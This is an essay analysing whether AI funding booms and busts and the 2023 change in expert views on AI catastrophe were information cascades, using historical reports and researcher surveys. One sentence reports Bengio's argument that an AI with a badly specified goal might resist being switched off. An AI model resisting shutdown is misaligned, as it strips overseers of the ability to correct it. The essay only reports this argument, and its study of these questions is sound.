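From the 1950s, US government agencies paid for research on translating Russian documents by computer. In April 1964 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, began to review this work for the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. In its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and advised the agencies to spend their money on other things. Hutchins, in *ALPAC* (1996), credits the report with ending substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

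The committee had good evidence that the research had failed to meet its own goals. People took about twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation, so a human translation was cheaper for any document with more than twenty readers. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors could take as few as 65. There was also no shortage of translators for computers to relieve, since about 500 were registered for work in Washington and no government translation post was vacant.

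Insiders had been losing confidence for years. Two committee members had worked on machine translation and given it up, and several university projects had ended before the report came out. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, wrote that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. The committee's list of grants only partly supports this. The table gives the two largest sponsors' spending in millions of dollars. The Air Force figures are for fiscal years, and the National Science Foundation's grants are totaled here by award date.

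| Year | Air Force | National Science Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| 1965 (foundation to June) | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The Air Force cut its support by more than half between 1959 and 1962, and the CIA's direct grants ended in March 1963, but the National Science Foundation gave more every year from 1960 to 1964. The Air Force figures are also uncertain, because Hutchins suspects that up to two thirds of that money went on computer equipment. He estimates that total spending on machine translation itself was $12–13 million, well below the ALPAC committee's figure of $19.8 million. At least one large sponsor was still increasing its support when the committee began work, so the report probably did affect later funding.

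It did not break a cascade, though, because opinion was already divided. Pierce wrote in 1965 that the committee had found "strongly held but often conflicting opinions" about the promise of machine translation. The doubts were also expressed openly, whereas before an avalanche they would be hidden.

The consensus that followed the report is a better candidate for a cascade. The committee had considered only how well machines met the US government's need for Russian translations. According to Hutchins, the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless in general, and for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in it. Most of these people had no evidence apart from the report. But scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who used unedited machine translations themselves, told their managers that they were satisfied, mainly because the translations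 came quickly.

### Perceptrons

A perceptron is a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it with money from the US Navy. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks can't perform some simple tasks.

The best-known task that a perceptron can't do is to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron gives the inputs weights a and b, and answers "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t can't be negative. With one input on, the answer must be "yes", so a and b must each exceed t. With both on, the total is then more than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes".

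Adding a layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but researchers lacked a good general method for training networks with more than one layer. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons in this way would be fruitless. In the standard story, their book persuaded everyone else and stopped research on neural networks until the 1980s.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes this. He argues that symbolic AI, a rival approach that represents knowledge as explicit rules and statements, was becoming established and needed to justify its position, and that this led people to see the book as proof that neural networks had to be abandoned. The leaders of symbolic AI controlled much of the money and authority in the field. Researchers closer to the work interpreted the same results in different ways. Papert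 (1988) didn't accept the standard story either, calling it "a romantic story" in which he had been given a part.

*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) traces how the controversy ended separately for three groups of researchers, and treats training multilayer networks as the field's main obstacle. A shared obstacle is a better explanation than a broken cascade for why all three groups gave up, because each could run into it without watching the others.

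Any mathematician could check the theorem, so it was not a noisy signal like those in the cascade models. Extending its conclusion from simple perceptrons to all neural networks was a matter of opinion, and copying may have influenced that opinion. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The major textbooks of the period dealt only with symbolic methods. A popular one from 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt had achieved any success.

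These books represented roughly one or two schools of thought, but a student who read several of them could easily have thought that several experts had examined neural networks and rejected them. The negative consensus lasted until the 1980s, when researchers showed that back-propagation could train multilayer networks. This new evidence directly addressed the point in doubt, so people had good reason to change their minds regardless of what their colleagues did.

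### The Lighthill report

Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill to survey AI. Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician with no background in the field. He submitted his report in 1972 after 39 days' work, and the council published it in 1973.

Lighthill divided AI into industrial automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of building robots. He supported the first two and thought the bridge had failed. One reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion, which he also raised against automated theorem-proving. A program with ten options at every step must consider ten times as many sequences for each further step it looks ahead, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further.

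This was a real technical difficulty, but it may not explain why the council acted. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archives to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report appeared to be independent. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. If he is right, the main decision came before the disclosure that supposedly caused it. Agar's evidence fits this account, but it would also fit a council that had doubts and wanted someone to confirm them.

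Experts do not seem to have changed sides in large numbers. The council printed several comments along with the report. The computer scientist Roger Needham broadly agreed with it, Michie objected strongly, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who also worked at Edinburgh, disputed only one point. In the United States, John McCarthy, a founder of the field, rejected Lighthill's division of it. But Lighthill had to convince only the council, which, as McCarthy noted in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, was the main funder of university science in Britain and wanted the report to help it decide on AI grant requests.

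AI research at Edinburgh continued but was reorganized. The university created a Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974 and put Michie in a separate unit, according to the University of Edinburgh's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI there to flourish, though he was not a neutral judge of his own report.

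Many histories say that the report also chilled AI research abroad, beginning a "first AI winter" that lasted from 1974 to 1980. Haigh doubts that this winter happened. The main American society for AI enthusiasts grew from 1,241 members when the report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978, and books mentioned AI more and more often. He also argues that any trouble at the leading American laboratories may have come from Congress, which in 1973 barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without a direct military use. Membership measures interest, not funding, so his figures are compatible with real cuts at a few famous laboratories, but they are hard to reconcile with a general loss of faith in AI.

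### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

Historians agree much more about the slump that began in the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers worked out by interviewing specialists. The most famous, XCON, started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders into manufacturing plans for the computer maker DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

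The boom has several features of a cascade. Haigh notes that almost every textbook or magazine account of expert systems repeated the XCON story, so many companies probably invested because of one success. Governments also followed one another. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project, and the United States, Britain and Europe responded with large programmes, including DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. But governments that feared falling behind Japan had reason to match its investment even if they thought success unlikely, whereas followers in an information cascade act on what they infer others know.

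If the boom was a fragile cascade, a warning from well-informed insiders should have damaged it. The field got one in 1984, in a panel discussion at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The panellists included John McDermott, who had designed XCON, and Drew McDermott of Yale, who described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. As a worst case, Drew McDermott imagined that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan's project would come to nothing, every start-up would fail and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He called this unlikely, but said some people were already calling it the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

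Investment continued for about three more years. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its plan for a self-driving military vehicle, the test case for the initiative, and its managers turned to high-performance computing. The long delay is evidence against a thin cascade. It is also evidence against an avalanche of hidden doubts, because experienced researchers had voiced theirs in public. Their warnings may have had little effect because newcomers had good jobs to protect and investors cared more about whether other investors would keep paying. Most people who heard the warnings may also have taken them for ordinary caution.

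Customers' disappointment explains the collapse better. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC itself had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language. They lost their market when cheaper general-purpose machines could run Lisp well enough. Each customer could learn all this from its own experience.

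Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began at about the same time, with equally bold and disputed ideas, impressive prototypes and start-ups close to universities. But companies could use relational databases without rare skills, and that industry thrived. Enthusiasm alone therefore probably does not explain why expert systems were fragile.

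Copying may still have affected when customers left. Customers who had bad years of their own could have waited to see whether others would give up, like the firms in Caplin and Leahy's model, and then left together. Showing this would require dated records of who cancelled and what they knew about other customers.

### When a few funders decide

A cascade needs many people who watch one another. But early AI had few sponsors, so a handful of officials could start or end a boom without persuading anyone else. If one agency pays for 70% of a field's research and stops, funding falls by 70% even if nobody else changes their mind.

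According to Haigh, AI depended heavily on government agencies because a few well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced almost nothing that businesses wanted to buy. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world, and it chose its grantees without formal competition. Funding for machine translation was nearly as concentrated. In 1964 all the main sponsors turned to the same committee for advice, and the Air Force and the National Science Foundation supplied 82% of the funding that committee listed.

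Unlike a general cascade, this explanation predicts that funding should fall where the sponsor operates but hold up elsewhere, and that researchers should stay interested after the cut. Both happened to some extent. Membership of the American AI society almost tripled after the Lighthill report. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the American and British boom collapsed. A machine translation project at the University of Texas ended in 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

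Because AI researchers had few sponsors, they had to convince each agency that a breakthrough was close, so their stated expectations were probably higher than their private ones. When the funding ended, they had less reason to exaggerate, and their stated expectations could fall sharply without much change in what they believed.

The explanation works well for 1966 and 1973. It works less well for the late 1980s, when hundreds of private customers as well as DARPA gave up, and for neural networks, where the opinions of textbook writers seem to have mattered as much as grants. It also doesn't explain why the few officials changed their minds. In 1966 they had a report full of measurements showing that the machines were slow, inaccurate and unnecessary.

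### The hype cycle

Many people would describe these episodes using the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. On this curve, expectations for a new technology climb to a peak as it attracts attention, fall when it disappoints, and then rise slowly to a realistic level as people learn what it is good for.

The curve shows expectations rising and falling but doesn't explain why. Copying, exaggerated grant applications and honest mistakes about how hard the problems are could all produce a peak and a trough. The curve also includes a recovery, but expectations may not recover after a cascade breaks or a technology fails.

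The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of technologies had moved along the curve roughly as expected. Many appeared on the charts once and then vanished, and some important ones were never on them before they succeeded. People remember the technologies that fit the curve, much as they remember the medical practices that collapsed.

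AI fits the curve only if it counts as one technology. Expert systems never regained their former place. Neural networks recovered, but researchers developed them for years under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition because "AI" had come to mean symbolic methods. The boom of the 2010s therefore came largely from work that the earlier AI boom had left out.

### Present expectations and the DeepSeek shock

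The conditions that made early AI vulnerable have partly gone. Companies now sell AI systems to very large numbers of customers, so the field no longer depends on convincing one or two funding agencies. But spending on data centres is still concentrated, and a few large technology companies could cut it sharply.

Some of today's expectations rest on observed results. Researchers can measure how well a model performs on tasks it has not seen, and revenue from customers who pay out of their own earnings shows that some people find the product useful. Neither guarantees that an investment will be profitable. The expert system XCON saved money, but most companies couldn't use expert systems profitably.

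Other expectations are based on what investors have committed. A private company's valuation may come from a funding round in which one investor set the price and the rest followed, much as diners join a restaurant queue. A chip maker's sales are real revenue, but if the buyer pays with money raised from people who expect AI demand to grow, the sale is no better evidence of demand than their expectation. Anyone who treats the valuation, the data-centre plan and the chip order as separate signs of demand would then be counting the same belief three times.

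Investors had reason to question some of these beliefs on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had earlier reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, excluding research and earlier experiments. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, fell by 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record.

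A fall of that size doesn't require a cascade. Suppose a share is worth 100 if demand for chips keeps growing and 40 if cheap models reduce it. An investor who is 80% sure of growth values the share at 88. A 17% fall takes the price to 73, which is what the share is worth to an investor who is 55% sure. One contrary signal that is right about 77% of the time would justify that drop in confidence. The values of 100 and 40 are invented, but the example shows how a moderate shift in belief can wipe out a huge amount of market value.

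The timing is better evidence that investors watched one another. The price collapsed a week after R1 became public and a month after the training cost did. Investors may have needed time to understand the news, or they may have reacted only once they saw that others were worried.

Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day and had almost returned to their earlier price by late February. They fell again that spring, when new US tariffs hit the whole market, but had passed their old level by the summer. The disclosure therefore moved the price sharply for about a month but did not reverse the consensus. A cascade may have broken and re-formed, or investors may have looked more closely and decided that cheaper models would increase demand for chips. In early February, Alphabet and Amazon announced that they would spend more on data centres in 2025 than in 2024. This reassured Nvidia's shareholders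 about its orders, though it was better evidence of other companies' spending plans than of what AI would earn.

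## Whether the 2023 turn in AI risk views was a cascade

Public statements about AI catastrophe changed abruptly in the spring of 2023, when two of the field's most respected researchers began warning that AI could lead to human extinction and several heads of AI companies signed the same warning. A few famous people clearly changed their minds, but anonymous surveys suggest that most AI researchers changed their forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive much more than their estimates of how dangerous it would be.

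### The events of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Geoffrey Hinton did not. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

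On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google and could now talk freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio published the essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* three weeks later, and two more essays over the summer. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

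Bengio signed the March letter before Hinton said anything in public, so he can't have been copying Hinton's announcement. But the two are old colleagues and may well have influenced each other in private.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. In interviews that month he explained his change of mind by comparing language models with brains. The largest models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that its way of learning might be better than the brain's.

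He had also been trying to design low-power computers that work more like brains, which made him notice an advantage of ordinary digital ones. Thousands of copies of a model can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing the numbers that store it, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words.

Very little of this was private information. Anyone could pay to use GPT-4, and computer scientists had known for decades that digital systems can be copied exactly. Unlike most people, Hinton had long experience studying how brains learn, so he was a good judge of how surprising the new models were. People who took his departure to mean he had seen something alarming inside Google were probably reading too much into it.

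Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had once placed human-level AI decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years or decades. His May essay argues that brains are a kind of machine, so a computer could in principle match them, and that it would then soon surpass them because computers can share what they learn much faster. The essay adds that if someone gave such a system a harmful or badly specified goal, it might resist being switched off, since staying on helps with almost any goal. This argument does not rely on how many experts agree. Bengio has also said that he knew such arguments for years without taking them to heart, partly because it was painful to think that his life's work might do harm.

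Both men relied on the argument about copying and sharing, so their opinions are not independent signals. Suppose an onlooker starts at even odds and treats each of the three prizewinners as right 70% of the time. If all three judged independently, two votes for serious danger and one against would leave the onlooker with a 0.7 probability of serious danger. If Bengio had only followed Hinton, his vote would add no information and the probability would be 0.5. The right figure is probably somewhere between the two.

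In 2024 Hinton said that his own estimate of the existential risk from AI was above 50%, but that he usually gave a figure of 10–20% because people he respected thought the risk was lower. Deferring to them made him sound less worried, whereas in a cascade of alarm it would have made him sound more worried.

### Why LeCun didn't

LeCun also expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually. In 2023 he argued that language models were not close, because they had little grasp of the physical world and couldn't plan. He also argued that their mistakes would accumulate, since they write one word at a time. If each word had an independent 1% chance of taking an answer off course, a 100-word answer would stay on course only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The weak point in this argument is the assumption of independence, because a model that can notice its own mistakes can also correct them.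 LeCun had proposed a different design in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so his doubts about language models predated the new alarm.

He had a separate reason for thinking that advanced AI would be controllable. He thought the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species and doesn't come with intelligence. He expected engineers to give machines safe objectives and fix faults as they found them, as they did with aircraft.

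LeCun and Hinton disagreed about how soon very capable AI would arrive and whether people could control it. GPT-4 was strong evidence on timing but much weaker evidence on whether a far more capable system would have dangerous goals.

LeCun's public dissent also fits badly with a strict cascade. He worked for Meta, which had a commercial interest in people staying calm about AI, but the technical part of his argument had already been published.

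### What researchers said anonymously

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with one from 2016. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of the 2024 figures in the table come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

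| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance that machines outdo people at every task | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Share who want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Not asked | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% | 72% |

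*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the 2022 forecast as 2059, and the later paper gives it as 2060. In 2024 the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, some from people they had invited by mistake.

Forecasts of timing moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023. Grace and colleagues checked the shift among people who received the question in the same form in 2022 and 2023, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The exact dates are less reliable, because they depend on how the question is asked. Respondents put the year in which the chance would reach 50% 17 years away when asked to name it, but 34 years away when asked to give probabilities for fixed years. They also put the automation of all occupations decades later than the automation of all tasks, although the two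 are nearly the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both questions in a reanalysis, which suggests a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though they moved later for 11 of the tasks. Researchers seem to have revised their general impression of how fast AI was advancing more than their view of particular skills. Social influence could have caused this, but so could a single model that was suddenly quite good at many things.

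### Whether estimates of the risk moved

The 5% and 10% medians come from a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Only 149 people answered it in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023, so a moderate change between those years could easily have gone unnoticed.

An older question gives a better comparison, with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. It asks people to assume that machines will one day outdo humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents also put slightly less on extremely good outcomes, so they had probably moved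 away from extreme answers in general rather than become less worried in particular.

Newspapers treated the 5% figure as a new cause for alarm when the 2023 results came out, although the equivalent figure had also been 5% in 2016. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in early January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

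The doubling of the median in 2024 reflects a small but probably real increase in people's estimates. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump straight from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the extinction question gave at least 10%, so a rise of only three percentage points would bring the median to 10%. Across the survey's three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. The mean rose from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3% in 2024.

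By comparison, the same researchers' mean answers in 2023 differed by seven percentage points between the extinction question (16.2%) and the question about long-run outcomes (9%). The wording of the question affected answers more than the year did.

### Did researchers copy Hinton and Bengio?

Hinton and Bengio both announced that they now thought very capable AI was closer than they had believed and might be catastrophic. Researchers who deferred to them should have changed their minds about both the timing and the risk. If one respondent in five had raised their estimate of an extremely bad outcome from 5% to 25%, the mean would have risen by four points, but it fell by five. Unless something else was pushing estimates down at the same time, the two men's view of the risk had not spread to large numbers of researchers by October 2023.

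Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and in 2023, after the letter and the statement, 55% still did. Many of them may have been thinking of the general public's concerns, but if Hinton and Bengio had won over the profession, this share should have dropped further.

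Copying is harder to rule out for timelines. The 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT existed, and the 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, after GPT-4, the letter, Hinton's departure and the statement. By then, every respondent had been exposed to both the new models and famous people's reactions to them. There seems to be no survey from the eight days between GPT-4 and the letter, and no record of which respondents had heard of Hinton's warning, though either would have helped a great deal in separating the two influences.

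There are signs that researchers pick up their timelines partly from those around them. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outdo humans 11 years sooner than other researchers did, and Grace and colleagues found a gap between Asia and North America in all three surveys they compared. Researchers on both continents read the same papers and use mostly the same models, so the difference is more likely to come from local opinion or from how they interpret the question.

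The best data on who defers to whom come from a different group. In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people discuss AI risk, whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, an analyst who had written a long report on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, and everyone else was named far less often.

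The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that the timelines of a community with thousands of members depended heavily on about half a dozen people, who also read one another. If a large part of that community announces that AI is near, an onlooker should count it as a handful of opinions. But the survey predates GPT-4, and most of these people were already worried, so it offers little evidence about why Hinton, or a typical author at an AI conference, changed their mind in 2023.

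People who hear each other's opinions don't always come to agree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) spent months exchanging arguments. Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts' final median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

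### Did everyone respond to the same evidence?

If researchers were mainly reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, it makes sense that their predicted dates became much earlier while their risk estimates stayed flat. The models could already do things that many researchers had expected to take years. But they provided much less evidence about whether people could control far more capable AI, which is what the risk estimates depend on. Respondents also answer the question about long-run outcomes on the assumption that human-level machines will arrive, so an earlier arrival date need not change their answers.

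Experts who saw the same evidence came to opposite conclusions. GPT-4 made Hinton think that digital learning might be better than the brain's, while LeCun saw the same model as a system that couldn't plan. A clinical trial that counts deaths leaves less room for such disagreement. People's interpretations of GPT-4 depended on what they already believed about intelligence, so common evidence better explains why many people changed their views at the same time than what each of them concluded.

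It also doesn't fully explain the two famous converts, because much of what persuaded them was old. Hinton could have made his argument about copying at any time in the previous thirty years, and Bengio had known the case for catastrophic risk long before he acted on it. The new models seem to have prompted both of them to reconsider older arguments. This is a reasonable way to change one's mind, but the size of the change is a poor guide to how much they learned in March 2023.

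The 2023 turn showed little sign of being an informational avalanche. The public case consisted mostly of arguments and of models anybody could try, rather than findings researchers had kept to themselves.

### Had people been hiding their worries?

Hinton's story involves some preference falsification. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned, and he later explained that he left so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google. But he also said that he had only recently changed his mind, so his job seems to have delayed his public warnings by a matter of months.

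Other insiders may have held back for longer. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately." This is one person's account of two companies, given three years after the 2023 turn.

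For the wider profession, the anonymous surveys provide a record of private opinion that most historical cases lack. In the summer of 2022, 48% of respondents already gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Very few of the people who held these views had expressed them in public.

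That silence needn't mean they were misrepresenting their views. A researcher who works on image recognition and thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster in forty years' time may never have had a reason to mention it. Only 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Showing falsification would require evidence that researchers told colleagues the risk was negligible while telling the survey otherwise, and nobody seems to have collected such data.

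The surveys show that worry had grown before 2023. The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, and by two points between 2022 and 2023, so most of the change in attitudes to safety came before Hinton left Google. The median chance researchers gave to an extremely good outcome also fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022.

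### Or did the worried get louder?

Many of the signatories of 2023 had been saying much the same thing for years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, described his concern in 2014 in terms that AI Impacts has used in its surveys ever since. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. They gained an audience in 2023 because more than a hundred million people had tried ChatGPT.

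A signature is also a coarse action, like adopting or rejecting in the binary model. People who put the chance of extinction at 5% and at 50% can both sincerely agree that reducing it should be a global priority, so hundreds of experts could have signed the May statement without any of them changing their minds. In 2015, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed a milder letter from the Future of Life Institute about research to keep AI beneficial. Their later disagreement shows how little their signatures had revealed about what each of them believed.

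Louder speech can still change minds eventually, because it may prompt people to think about the question for the first time. The small rise in estimated risk by December 2024 would fit such a slow effect, but it would fit a response to another year of better models equally well.

### What other surveys add

Surveys of other groups since then have given very different numbers, mostly because they reached different people. Attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from the one that AI researchers had answered with 5%. Their median answer before the talks began was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns about selection and framing effects in expert surveys generally.

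In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts prioritized AI risks using the Delphi method, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. This can improve estimates, but it also means that the final agreement partly reflects the participants' influence on one another. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

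Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos from day to day.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues similarly found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Perhaps the arguments are good and convince those who study them. Alternatively, worried people may be more likely to study them, or people who spend time with safety researchers may absorb their opinions. Distinguishing these explanations would require surveying the same people over several years, but AI Impacts draws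 a new sample each time.

Opinions about what to do have shifted more slowly than the headlines suggest. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future. In 2024, 34% did, although the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If the question and the sample were comparable, that would be a much larger shift than any in 2023.

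Short timelines have also spread beyond AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in 2026 of when an AI model will complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Superforecasters have no careers in AI to protect and were the sceptics in 2022, at least about extinction, so their forecasts are some evidence that people were responding to visible progress itself. However, superforecasters also read what AI researchers write, which may have influenced their forecasts.

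### The likeliest explanation

For published researchers' views on the risk, a cascade is the least likely of the four explanations, because those views hardly changed. Their timelines did change, and the obvious cause is that they had all just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. How much they also influenced one another is unknown and, given when the surveys took place, will probably remain unknown.

The change in public debate came mainly from people who had been worried for years and suddenly had an audience. Hinton and Bengio, the important exceptions, changed their minds for reasons they explained in detail and others could check. Their reputations made it much easier for less famous colleagues to speak up.

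Copying is more plausible among people with no evidence of their own. A journalist or government minister in May 2023 could see a list of eminent signatories but couldn't easily judge the arguments, and may have treated several hundred names as several hundred independent judgments. They would have learned more from the previous summer's survey, in which nearly half of the researchers had already given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

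## Whether stated concern about AI catastrophe could unwind

Public concern about AI catastrophe has faded once since 2023, and it came back stronger in 2026. Concern based mainly on the views of a few famous people should be easy to lose. Politicians and the press did lose interest quickly, but researchers' estimates of the risk didn't fall.

### The ebb of 2024 and 2025

Governments were the first to become less concerned about AI catastrophe. At a summit in England in November 2023, more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against disasters. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January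 2025. A month later, France hosted a follow-up to the English summit, called the "AI Action Summit". The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

The press also became less receptive to warnings of AI catastrophe. Bloomberg Law published an essay called *The AI Doomers Are Losing the Argument*, using a common name for people who predict catastrophe. According to the Greek site Insider.gr, Bloomberg wrote in September 2026 that doomers had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years.

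OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It set records on benchmarks but disappointed many users (Obsolete, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*). David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong." In early 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that his doubts about such forecasts were no longer a minority view (*How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*).

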